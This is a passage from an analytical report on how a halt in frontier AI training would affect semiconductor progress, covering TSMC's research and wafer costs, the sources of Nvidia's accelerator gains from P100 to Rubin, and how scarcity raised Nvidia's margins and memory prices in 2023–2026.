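Dividends would also take some of the money. TSMC plans to pay NT$24 a share in 2026, or about $19 billion in total, and has promised steady increases. If it kept that promise, only about $11 billion a year would be left for factories. But Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)* puts its net cash at $93.6 billion, enough for about nine years of research at the present rate.

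TSMC would need far fewer new factories in any case. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which he said would probably pay for four or more factories, including packaging plants. That suggests up to $25 billion each. One or two such factories might be enough to start production on a new node for phone makers, and TSMC could spread the cost over several years. It could also reuse tools, since it already converts 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre wafers and would have plenty of spare equipment after losing its AI orders.

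Wei said the timing of the Arizona factories would depend on the market, so TSMC could delay them within months. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, expects chipmakers to "feel it quickly" if AI developers slow their work on new models (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). But it takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and reach high-volume production, so a cut in research during the first year of a halt might not affect chips until the 2030s.

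Customers also have to pay to design chips for a new node. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that designing a 2-nanometre chip costs about $725 million, including software and testing. That is less than $4 per phone when spread over 200 million phones, but $145 per chip for a company that sells 5 million, which is too much for most ordinary products. Apple and the largest suppliers of chips for Android phones could keep moving to new nodes without AI, but many smaller companies would stay on older ones.

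### How lost volume raises the price of a wafer

A node's research costs the same however many wafers TSMC sells, so each wafer has to carry a larger share of it when volume falls:

cost per wafer = materials, power and labour + factory cost ÷ wafers + research cost ÷ wafers

Factory costs behave in the same way once the factory exists, but TSMC can build less if it learns of the fall in time.

Suppose developing a node costs $18 billion, equal to three years of TSMC's average research spending between 2021 and 2025. A factory with its tools costs $25 billion and processes 50,000 wafers a month. Suppose also that TSMC expects to sell 100,000 wafers a month for five years, 60% of them to AI companies, so it needs two factories. Materials, power and labour add $4,000 a wafer. Apart from the research and factory costs, these figures are invented for the example.

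| | AI orders as planned | AI orders vanish before TSMC builds | AI orders vanish after TSMC builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Research per wafer | $3,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Factories and tools per wafer | $8,300 | $8,300 | $20,800 |
| Materials, power and labour | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total cost per wafer | $15,300 | $19,800 | $32,300 |

TSMC couldn't double its prices to phone makers to recover the cost of excess capacity. It would write off part of the investment and sell at whatever price filled its factories. Phone makers might then pay less for wafers than if AI orders had continued, much as memory buyers pay less in a slump.

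TSMC would decide whether to develop and equip the node after that, A14, knowing that the AI orders had gone. Without those orders, each wafer would cost about 29% more. TSMC says that A14 will fit almost 20% more transistors onto the same area than the 2-nanometre node, which would make each transistor about 17% cheaper if wafers cost the same on both nodes. With wafers costing 29% more, each transistor would cost about 8% more than on the 2-nanometre node, although A14 would still be faster or use less power.

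A wafer holds roughly 600 working phone chips of 1 square centimetre, so an extra $4,500 a wafer adds $7.50 to the cost of each chip. If TSMC kept its current gross margin of about 66%, the price of each chip would rise by $22. Apple could probably afford that in a phone that sells for $1,000, but a maker of cheap phones would look for an older process.

TSMC could also keep prices down by selling each node for longer. To hold the cost increase to 10% in this example, it would have to recover its research costs over a little more than eight years instead of five. The 7-nanometre node, launched in 2018, still provided 10% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so nodes can last that long. But TSMC would then have less reason to hurry the next node. A gap of four years between major nodes, instead of the recent two and a half to three, seems quite possible.

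### How TSMC replaced Huawei

TSMC has lost a very large customer before: Huawei, which was its second-largest after Apple and provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019. In May 2020 the US government banned chipmakers that used American technology from making Huawei's chips without a licence, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September.

TSMC's revenue didn't fall even in the first quarter without Huawei. Third-quarter revenue was $9.40 billion in 2019 (TSMC, 2019), $12.14 billion in 2020 (TSMC, 2020) and $14.88 billion in 2021 (TSMC, 2021). Huawei had raised the 2020 figure by stockpiling chips before the deadline. If Huawei supplied 12% to 14% of revenue just before it left, the other customers increased their purchases by about 40% in a year.

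TSMC's other customers had unusual reasons to buy so much. People who would have bought a Huawei phone bought another brand, and TSMC made the processors for many of those phones too. The pandemic had also raised sales of computers and phones, and a worldwide chip shortage led customers to compete for any capacity Huawei no longer used. In a worldwide AI halt, by contrast, no developer could take over the training runs that others had stopped.

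If a company loses a share *s* of its revenue, its remaining customers have to increase their purchases by s ÷ (1 − s) to make up for it. The table shows how long this would take if their purchases grew by 11% a year, as TSMC's smartphone revenue did in 2025.

| Lost share of revenue | Growth needed from other customers | Time at 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (Huawei) | 16% | 1.4 years |
| 20% (accelerators, low estimate) | 25% | 2.1 years |
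| 42% (accelerators, high estimate) | 72% | 5.2 years |
| 68% (all high-performance computing) | 213% | 10.9 years |

TSMC has a long queue of customers again in 2026, so if any one AI company stopped ordering, it could quickly resell that company's capacity. The queue wouldn't help much in a halt, because most of it is for AI chips. When an analyst asked in July about TSMC's growing dependence on a few customers, Wei said he wasn't concerned and pointed to the many new companies in AI. Having more AI customers protects TSMC if one of them fails, but a halt could reduce all their orders at once.

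### Phone and PC demand in 2026

Growth of 11% a year already looks optimistic. TSMC's smartphone revenue was just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as a year earlier, while its total revenue rose by 41%. Smartphone revenue fell 11% in the first quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), and another 4% in the second, then rose 10% in the third, when new iPhones usually bring an increase. TSMC's figures don't show how PCs are doing, because the company counts PC processors under high-performance computing.

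Wei said in July and October that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting consumer markets. TSMC is therefore planning cautiously for 2027, but it still expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity that year, for phones as well as AI. Makers of expensive phones evidently still want the newest process even though the wider market is weak.

Kumar, an electrical engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks the weakness extends beyond one bad year, because chips are getting more expensive to make while each generation brings smaller gains, and customers outside AI are reluctant to pay more. In his view, AI only postponed a problem the industry already faced. Without AI, he expects advanced chipmaking to become unsustainable unless the industry finds another reason for people to buy expensive chips.

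TSMC's accounts support a weaker version of this. Without AI, the company would have little use for much of the capacity it is building, and its next node might not lower the cost of a transistor. But phone makers alone spend about $39 billion a year at TSMC, nearly four times its likely research budget, and they care about the lower power use that new nodes still bring. Kumar himself suggests ways to cut costs that chipmakers could use during a halt, such as sharing research between companies and building processors from several smaller chips.

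AI demand also causes some of the weakness in phone and PC sales. Data centres compete with these devices for memory, which makes them more expensive, so a halt that reduced AI orders would probably help their sales. But the gain to TSMC would be small. A 20% rise in its smartphone revenue would add about $8 billion a year, compared with the $127 billion that high-performance computing now brings in.

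## Nvidia's accelerators from P100 to Vera Rubin: where the gains came from

Phone makers could keep paying for better transistors during a halt, but transistors explain only part of the improvement in accelerators. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose 37-fold from Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to its GB300 of 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

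The P100 had 15.3 billion transistors on a die (a single piece of silicon) of about 6 square centimetres. The GB300 has 208 billion on two dies that together cover about 16 square centimetres. Those figures allow a rough split of the gain:

200 ≈ 2.6 × 5.2 × 15

Most of the gain in computing per dollar between 2016 and 2025 came from better design. Silicon area grew 2.6-fold, the number of transistors per square centimetre grew 5.2-fold, and each transistor did about 15 times as much work. Without that increase in work per transistor, a dollar in 2025 would have bought only about 2.5 times as much computing as in 2016, a gain of 11% a year instead of 49%. This estimate slightly understates the contribution of silicon, because part of the price increase came from Nvidia's higher margins.

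### Smaller transistors and more silicon

Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, and more of them fit on a die. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, estimates that better manufacturing tripled performance per watt between 2012 and 2024. That is about 10% a year. Over that period, Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one. The spacing of the metal wires on the chip, which he thinks matters more than the process names, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, although the names suggest a sevenfold improvement.

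Transistor density has improved faster than energy efficiency, so accelerators need more power. The A100 of 2020 used 400 watts, and the H100 of 2022 used 700.

Nvidia has also put more silicon into each product. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 8 square centimetres in one exposure, and Nvidia had nearly reached that limit by 2017. For the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, it joined two full-size dies with a connection fast enough for software to treat them as one processor, and Rubin also has two full-size dies.

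Advanced packaging lets Nvidia combine two dies in one accelerator, but two dies cost about twice as much to make as one. The extra silicon therefore raises performance per accelerator much more than performance per dollar. Buyers save some money because they need fewer boards, cables and cooling systems, but Epoch's measure excludes most of those costs.

### Matrix units and shorter numbers

Running an AI model is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. For each small step, an ordinary processor has to fetch and decode a separate instruction and collect the numbers it applies to. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, puts this overhead at 30 picojoules, compared with 1.5 picojoules for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total.

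In 2017 Nvidia's V100 introduced matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. They carry out 64 multiplications and 64 additions per instruction. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30, so each pair of one multiplication and one addition uses 140 ÷ 64, or about 2.2 picojoules, roughly a fourteenth of the previous 31.5.

Multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry. A chip multiplies much as people do long multiplication on paper, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 of these steps and two 4-bit numbers takes 16, so about four 4-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 8-bit multiplier.

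Halving the bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed instead of quadrupling it, because the wires that supply the chip's multipliers limit the gain. A 64-bit connection delivers eight 8-bit numbers or sixteen 4-bit numbers at a time, so it can supply only twice as many multipliers at 4 bits as at 8. Slides hosted by ACM, a computing society, list the A100's speed as 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits.

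Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so Nvidia needed extra techniques to keep models accurate. In its 4-bit format, NVFP4, each group of sixteen numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which stretches or shrinks the available values to suit that group. The shared factor adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits.

The chip also has to choose the largest value it will represent. A high limit leaves wide gaps between the available values, while a low limit cuts off unusually large numbers. The best limit, *s*, minimises the total squared error:

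error = (s² ÷ (3 × 4^B)) × P(|x| ≤ s) + E[(|x| − s)², counted only where |x| > s]

Here *B* is the number of bits, *x* is the number to store, *P* is a probability, and *E* is an average over all the numbers. The first term is the rounding error and the second is the error from cutting off large values. According to Dally, choosing the limit well makes 4-bit numbers almost as accurate as 6-bit numbers normally are.

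### Sparsity

Many of a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned, are close to zero and contribute little to its output. Sparsity means skipping them. Dally spent years looking for an efficient way to do this, because an irregular pattern of zeros disrupts hardware that works best on regular data.

Nvidia's solution, introduced with the A100, is to allow at most two non-zero weights in every group of four. Developers set the other two to zero and train the model a little more so that the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores only the remaining weights and a short record of their positions, which it uses to pick out the matching inputs. This halves the number of multiplications.

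Nvidia counts skipped multiplications as work done in its sparse speeds, so developers who don't prune their models this way don't get the higher speed. Epoch excludes sparsity. Its figures imply that an H100 performs about 16,000 trillion bit-operations a second (operations multiplied by bit width), which matches the chip's speed without sparsity.

### Memory and links between chips

Fast arithmetic is useful only if the chip receives data quickly enough. A language model answering a single user has to read nearly all its active weights from memory for every token, or piece of text. Suppose those weights take up 160 gigabytes. The B200 reads 8 terabytes a second, so reading them takes 20 milliseconds and the chip can produce at most 50 tokens a second. Rubin reads 19.2 terabytes a second, so its limit is 120 tokens a second. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each weight several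 times each time it is read, but each user then waits longer for an answer.

This makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) essential for inference. From the A100 to Rubin, memory speed rose almost tenfold, but the chip's speed in bit-operations rose 28-fold, so memory has become a tighter constraint.

The largest models don't fit on one accelerator, so developers divide each model's matrices among several. Each chip calculates its part, and the chips then combine their results. This happens many times for each token, so if the links between chips were slow, the chips would spend much of their time waiting.

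Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 accelerators through switches so that each can exchange data directly with any other. The switches also add up partial results as the data passes through, which roughly halves the traffic for the summing step. Dally says Nvidia packs the chips tightly because electrical signals at these speeds fade quickly along a cable.

NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that Rubin would have 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 3.6 terabytes a second for links to other accelerators. Its current specifications list 19.2 and 3, which are 13% and 17% lower. These reductions will affect many users, but they don't change the peak arithmetic speed that Epoch uses.

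### Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain

In 2023 Dally credited four sources for the gain in Nvidia's inference speed per chip between the K20X of 2012 and the H100. His later slides extended the comparison to the B200 and raised the total gain to 5,000-fold (Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*). The last column shows how much of each gain remains after correcting for number formats with fewer bits and excluding sparsity.

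| Source | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | K20X to B200, in Epoch's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two dies instead of one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 300 |

The specifications support the totals. Advertised speed rose from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100, a 1,015-fold gain, and to 20,000 trillion on the B200, a 5,076-fold gain. In Epoch's terms, the gain from the K20X to the B200 is 317-fold.

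The size of each individual factor is less certain. Up to the H100, The Next Platform attributes only a fourfold gain to shorter numbers and a hundredfold gain to architecture. It counts each halving of the bits as a doubling of speed, whereas Dally's sixteenfold figure implies a fourfold gain per halving. Both accounts attribute a 2.5-fold gain to manufacturing.

Dally's slides also show that energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold up to the B200. Every source in the table except the second die should save energy, but the factors for those sources multiply to 2,400, so some of those factors are probably too high or overlap. The small contribution from manufacturing looks more reliable, since he estimated it directly from performance per watt.

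### Why Nvidia's marketing shows larger gains

The next table extends the comparison to Rubin, using the specifications that NVIDIA publishes. The last column counts bit-operations without sparsity, as Epoch does.

| Chip | Advertised operations per second (trillion) | Format | Bit-operations per second (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.94 | 32-bit | 126 |
| P100 (2016) | 21.2 | 16-bit | 339 |
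| V100 (2017) | 125 | 16-bit | 2,000 |
| A100 (2020) | 1,248 | 8-bit, sparse | 4,990 |
| H100 (2022) | 4,000 | 8-bit, sparse | 16,000 |
| B200 (2024) | 20,000 | 4-bit, sparse | 40,000 |
| Rubin (2026) | 50,000 | 4-bit, sparse | 140,000 |

From the P100 to Rubin, the advertised speed rose about 2,400-fold and the adjusted speed about 410-fold. Most of the difference comes from counting a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one, and the rest comes from sparsity.

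NVIDIA (2026) claims a larger gain in the cost of running models. It says Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, cuts the cost of some AI work by up to 35 times compared with Hopper, the H100's generation. Epoch's measure shows only a 2.33-fold gain per dollar, but both figures could be accurate. The 35-fold claim comes from an inference benchmark in which memory, links and software all matter, and "up to" means that Nvidia chose a favourable case. If users want very fast answers, an older machine may have to serve so few at once that its cost per token rises sharply.

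Epoch's measure misses some real improvements, including those from software. Dally says that Nvidia's engineers made the H100 two and a half to three times faster on a standard set of benchmarks in six months without changing the hardware. Engineers could keep doing this under a training-only halt, and companies serving existing models would have a strong incentive to pay for it.

The hardware site Wccftech reported Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute than ten years earlier. A single chip accounts for a factor of about 2,400 at most, so most of the increase presumably comes from customers buying much larger systems. The claim is therefore little help in estimating how much compute a dollar buys.

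### Who else would pay for each improvement

Accelerators share some improvements with products that have other buyers, but several depend almost entirely on AI:

| Improvement | Customers outside data-centre AI |
|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | Makers of phones, PCs and ordinary servers |
| Several dies in a package | Makers of PC and server processors, usually in smaller packages |
| Matrix units and shorter numbers | Gamers, and makers of phones and PCs with AI features |
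| HBM | Mainly builders of supercomputers and network equipment |
| Rack-scale links | Builders of supercomputers |

Of the improvements aimed at AI, matrix units have the widest use. Nvidia's gaming cards use them to generate parts of an image, so gamers would still pay for some development during a halt. But gaming chips need far fewer of them and have little use for the memory and links that let thousands of accelerators work together.

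In an earlier quarter, Nvidia's networking revenue rose 162% from a year before to $8.2 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, attributed the increase to the links in GB200 and GB300 systems. Networking revenue that quarter was about half of Nvidia's gaming revenue for the whole fiscal year.

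Supercomputer builders would be a poor substitute for the demand lost if frontier AI training halted. They need 64-bit arithmetic for much of their work, and Nvidia has stopped improving the ordinary 64-bit units on its main accelerators. The speed of these units rose from 34 trillion operations a second on Hopper to 40 trillion on Blackwell, then fell to 33 trillion on Rubin. Nvidia now speeds up 64-bit matrix calculations by combining several operations on numbers with fewer bits, but it has clearly designed Rubin around AI.

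The same choice explains much of Rubin's improvement over Blackwell. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors and is about 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits, assuming Blackwell runs at half its 8-bit speed there, as is usual. At 8 and 4 bits, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast. The additional 2.2-fold gain apparently came from devoting more of the chip to 8- and 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia would have had little reason to do without AI customers.

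Dally also describes hardware progress as driven by demand. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt quotes him as saying that the growth of language models has been "setting the pace for us in the hardware industry". Dally works for Nvidia, which sells the chips, but the changes in Rubin's design support his view.

Nvidia didn't always need large AI sales to make a large improvement. The V100 was almost six times as fast as the P100 by Epoch's measure, the biggest step in the table, and it arrived when games still brought in most of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia was investing in a market it expected to grow. It would have much less reason to make a similar investment under a full halt with no end date.

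### Research spending and the yearly release schedule

Nvidia's research spending has more than doubled in two years, though revenue has grown faster. The yearly figures come from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*, and the last row comes from the company's quarterly filing. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

| Period | Revenue, $ billion | Research, $ billion | Research as share of revenue |
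|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 14% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 130.5 | 12.9 | 10% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 215.9 | 18.5 | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 81.6 | 6.3 | 8% |

Nvidia earned about $22 billion in revenue from customers outside data centres in fiscal 2026. If it spent 14% of that on research, the same share of total revenue as in fiscal 2024, its research budget would be about $3 billion a year, a sixth of what it was in fiscal 2026.

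With $3 billion a year, Nvidia could still design accelerators. Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. Assuming $500,000 per person-year, that would cost $1.5 billion, spread over several years. But the Vera Rubin platform also needed a central processor, several network chips and a great deal of software, so Nvidia would probably have to choose between its gaming products and a full AI system.

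Higher research spending has not clearly made the silicon itself improve faster. From the V100 to the H100, each a single die near the maximum size, speed in bit-operations grew 52% a year. From the H100 to Rubin it grew 72% a year, but Rubin has two dies, and the speed of each die grew 45% a year. This suggests that halving Nvidia's research budget would slow accelerator design by much less than half. It doesn't show that the spending was wasted, because research takes years to affect products and much of the new money went into other parts of the system.

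Nvidia used to release a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years: the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the first Blackwell chips in 2024. The GB300 followed in 2025 and Rubin in 2026, and the roadmap has a new product for each of the next two years. In January 2026 Jensen Huang referred to an "annual cadence" (IT-Online). In November Kress said the roadmap was progressing as planned, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*.

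However, Nvidia still releases entirely new designs every two years. The GB300 is an improved Blackwell chip, and Rubin Ultra puts more Rubin dies in each package. In Epoch's data, the GB300 delivers 32% more performance per dollar than the previous year's GB200.

During a halt, Nvidia could cancel these intermediate products first. Buyers would wait longer for some of the improvement, but the long-term rate would stay the same if new designs still arrived on time and brought as much improvement as before. Delaying the new designs would do more harm. At 49% a year, a 2.2-fold improvement takes two years. If that took three years instead, the rate would fall to about 30% a year.

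### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Accelerator design could also continue through Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. At the end of 2025, Epoch rated Trainium2 at 4.38 times the H100's performance per dollar, placing it between the GB300 and Google's TPU v6e. But Epoch's prices for the Google and Amazon chips don't include a margin like Nvidia's, and the GB300 would also compare well if it were priced at production cost.

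Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips reduce the industry's dependence on Nvidia more than its dependence on AI. Google uses TPUs for its own services as well as for frontier models, so it would have some reason to improve them even during a full halt. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs directly to other companies. Amazon's cloud business would still want cheaper inference if only training were halted, but it would have much less use for new Trainium chips if customers stopped running AI models.

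Google's and Amazon's custom chips also need TSMC's newest processes, advanced packaging and HBM. If suppliers stopped improving these for lack of orders, the custom chips would lose much of the same progress as Nvidia's. Amazon also still relies on Nvidia. In August 2026 it was planning to acquire another two million Nvidia GPUs, according to ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’*.

### Which gains are running out

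Complex instructions can improve efficiency only a little further. Dally says that instruction overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs is about 11% of the energy spent on arithmetic, compared with 2,000% before matrix units. Eliminating it would therefore improve efficiency by at most about 11%.

Number formats also have much less room to shrink than they did. Nvidia went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. Those would be difficult because, under the error formula, each lost bit quadruples the rounding error at a given limit. The Next Platform reported that Dally had earlier thought inference wouldn't go much below four bits, since accuracy begins to suffer appreciably.

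He was more optimistic in his 2026 talk. He said formats could go well below four bits and hinted that future GPUs would use new methods, though he accepted that the next step would be harder than the move from 32 bits to 16. Even if that step succeeds, Epoch's measure will show no improvement unless halving the bits more than doubles the speed. AI developers would still benefit, because shorter numbers take up less memory and travel faster between chips.

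Rubin devotes more of its silicon to low-precision arithmetic, but Nvidia can't repeat that shift many times because each one leaves less of the chip for everything else. Sparsity may offer more gains. Chips could skip more than half of a model's weights, as well as near-zero values that arise while the model runs. "We’re not done with sparsity," Dally said in 2023, in an article that StatNano (2023) reposted. But developers have to produce models that stay accurate with so many zeros, and irregular patterns of zeros are still hard for the hardware to handle.

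Reducing data movement is another way to improve efficiency. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator, arithmetic used about 47% of the energy, and memory and data movement used most of the rest. Eliminating every use of energy except arithmetic would therefore only roughly double efficiency. Memory bandwidth and links have more room to improve, but they also depend most on AI customers.

In 2024, Dally expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. He didn't list manufacturing, and in 2026 he said that Nvidia saw "diminishing returns" from new semiconductor technology. He therefore expects little from the manufacturing improvements that phone makers would keep funding.

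In the 2026 talk, he thought there was "room for a bunch of doublings" and suggested that Nvidia might double performance with every GPU generation. If new designs came every two years at the same price, price-performance would improve by 41% a year, a little below Epoch's trend. If prices rose by 20% per generation, it would improve by 29% a year. Accelerator progress could therefore slow noticeably even without a halt, and comparing progress under a halt with the past rate of 49% would exaggerate the halt's effect.

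## The shortage since 2023: how strong demand raises the price of computing

A better accelerator doesn't always make computing cheaper. When buyers want more chips than the industry can produce, sellers can keep much of the gain by charging more. A halt in AI training could reverse this for a time.

### Slow progress until mid-2024, then a doubling each year

Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year averages two different periods. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The values in the table are calculated from Epoch's quarterly data using its formula, scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

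| Quarter | Spending, $ billion | Blackwell share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

The timing of new chips explains most of the slow period, rather than the rush of orders, even though spending rose sevenfold during it. Most of the money went to the H100 and the closely related H200 until late 2024, and a chip already on sale can become better value only if its price falls. Epoch estimates that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024. It gives almost every other chip one fixed price, so its average price-performance can rise quickly only when buyers move to a different chip.

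The GB200 of late 2024 delivered 2.15 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did in early 2023. That is about 55% a year over seven quarters, close to the long-run trend. The slow and fast periods look like two parts of an ordinary product cycle.

Export controls also lowered the average. By mid-2024 buyers were spending $2.8 billion a quarter on the H20, a chip Nvidia had slowed down so it could be sold in China. The H20 scored only 0.31. Without it, the average would have risen by about 15% between the first and second rows of the table, instead of 6%.

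Scarcity probably did more to keep prices high throughout these years than to cause the change in how fast price-performance improved. Nvidia's profit margins give a rough idea of how much scarcity raised prices.

### Nvidia's margin before and during the boom

The last column of this table shows what Nvidia charged for each dollar of production cost. These company-wide figures come from its financial results, including NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* and NVIDIA (2025).

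| Quarter ending | Gross margin | Price per dollar of production cost |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 65.4% | $2.89 |
| October 2022 | 53.6% | $2.16 |
| January 2023 | 63.3% | $2.72 |
| January 2024 | 76.0% | $4.17 |
| October 2024 | 74.6% | $3.94 |
| October 2025 | 73.4% | $3.76 |
| October 2026 | 74.8% | $3.97 |

If Nvidia had earned its January 2022 margin in January 2024, with the same costs, its prices would have been 31% lower and a dollar would have bought 44% more computing. That is about eleven months of progress at Epoch's rate. This probably overstates the effect of scarcity, because data-centre chips carry higher margins than gaming cards and made up a much larger share of Nvidia's sales by 2024.

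The margin has hardly moved since then, so it can't explain the faster progress after mid-2024. Its fall from 76.0% to 73.4% by October 2025 would by itself have raised performance per dollar by about 11%, while Epoch's average more than doubled.

Margins on the chips themselves are higher still. In 2024 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the H100's margin above 85% and wrote that Nvidia had "supreme pricing power". According to TechRadar, the investment firm Raymond James estimated that an H100 cost $3,320 to make, which implies a margin of 89% at a price of $30,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's actual margins to be lower than such figures, because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in larger systems that probably have lower margins.

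The seller's margin alone can greatly change a chip's score, and Epoch prices Google's and Amazon's chips near cost. If Google had sold its TPU v6e at a 75% margin over that cost, the chip would have scored 1.47 at the end of 2025 instead of 5.88, putting it below the GB200. An H100 priced at Raymond James's figure for its production cost would have scored 7.8, ahead of the TPU.

A change in who makes the chips could therefore look like technical progress. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for only 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025 but raised Epoch's average by 7%. If large cloud companies shifted spending from Nvidia to their own chips during a halt, the average would rise even if no chip improved.

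### Memory prices and what they add to an accelerator

Memory prices rose much more steeply than Nvidia's. TrendForce estimated that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) then forecast a further rise of 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. Together, those increases would nearly triple the price in six months.

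Buyers got little more memory for the extra money. Samsung's DRAM revenue rose by 43% in the last quarter of 2025, mostly because its average price rose by about 40%. The industry's quarterly DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later, according to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*.

HBM prices followed with a delay. In mid-2025, HBM sold for more than four times as much as DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, and TrendForce expected its price to fall in 2026 (Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025)). But manufacturers make both on the same production lines, and a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers. For every $1 of DDR5 a memory maker could sell, it therefore needs to charge about $3.50 for the same amount of HBM to earn as much per wafer, before counting the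 cost of stacking. At the mid-2025 price of about $4, HBM was more profitable. After the price of DDR5 nearly tripled, the price of HBM would have had to rise about 2.5-fold to match DDR5's earnings per wafer.

By June 2026, TrendForce was forecasting that HBM contract prices would rise several-fold in 2027, according to a headline reposted by NewMaxx (*Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, 2026).

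The price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters for accelerators because HBM is their most expensive part. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, HBM accounts for $2,900 of a B200's production cost of about $6,400. If HBM cost 2.5 times as much, the chip would cost about $10,750 to make. At a 75% margin, its price would rise from $25,600 to $43,000, and a dollar would buy 40% less computing. If Nvidia added only the extra cost to the price, a dollar would buy 15% less.

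Nvidia may also respond by using less memory per chip. It was reportedly considering HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for Rubin Ultra, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply would be enough for 50% more chips. Epoch's measure would not reflect the lost memory, because peak speed would stay the same.

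### Why TSMC rationed its wafers instead of raising prices further

TSMC also raised its prices, but by much less. In June 2026 it was raising them by 5% to 10% on its 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre processes, according to Barchart. Epoch estimates that the computing silicon makes up less than 15% of a B200's production cost, so a 10% increase would add less than 1.5% to that cost.

TSMC mostly turned customers away. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, citing The Information, reports that the company refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said that demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what it could make, so it could have charged far more. TSMC therefore has less of a scarcity premium to lose than Nvidia or the memory makers, and a halt would probably lower wafer prices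 less than memory prices.

According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), electricity for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the tightest constraint became the chips themselves, especially memory and TSMC's wafers. TSMC used about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025 but around 100% from late that year, partly by postponing maintenance.

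CNAS attributes the shortage largely to chipmakers' caution. TSMC and the big memory makers had expanded for pandemic demand that didn't last, and they spent less on factories in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as orders for AI chips rose sharply. New factories take two to four years to build, so those decisions still limited supply in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

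CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China, and many of the executives it quotes benefit when demand sounds strong. But its account of factory spending comes from company filings, and refused orders are hard to explain without a shortage. If chipmakers were this careful about spending on factories during a boom, they would probably be much more careful after a government had halted their customers' main activity.

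### What companies paid to rent accelerators

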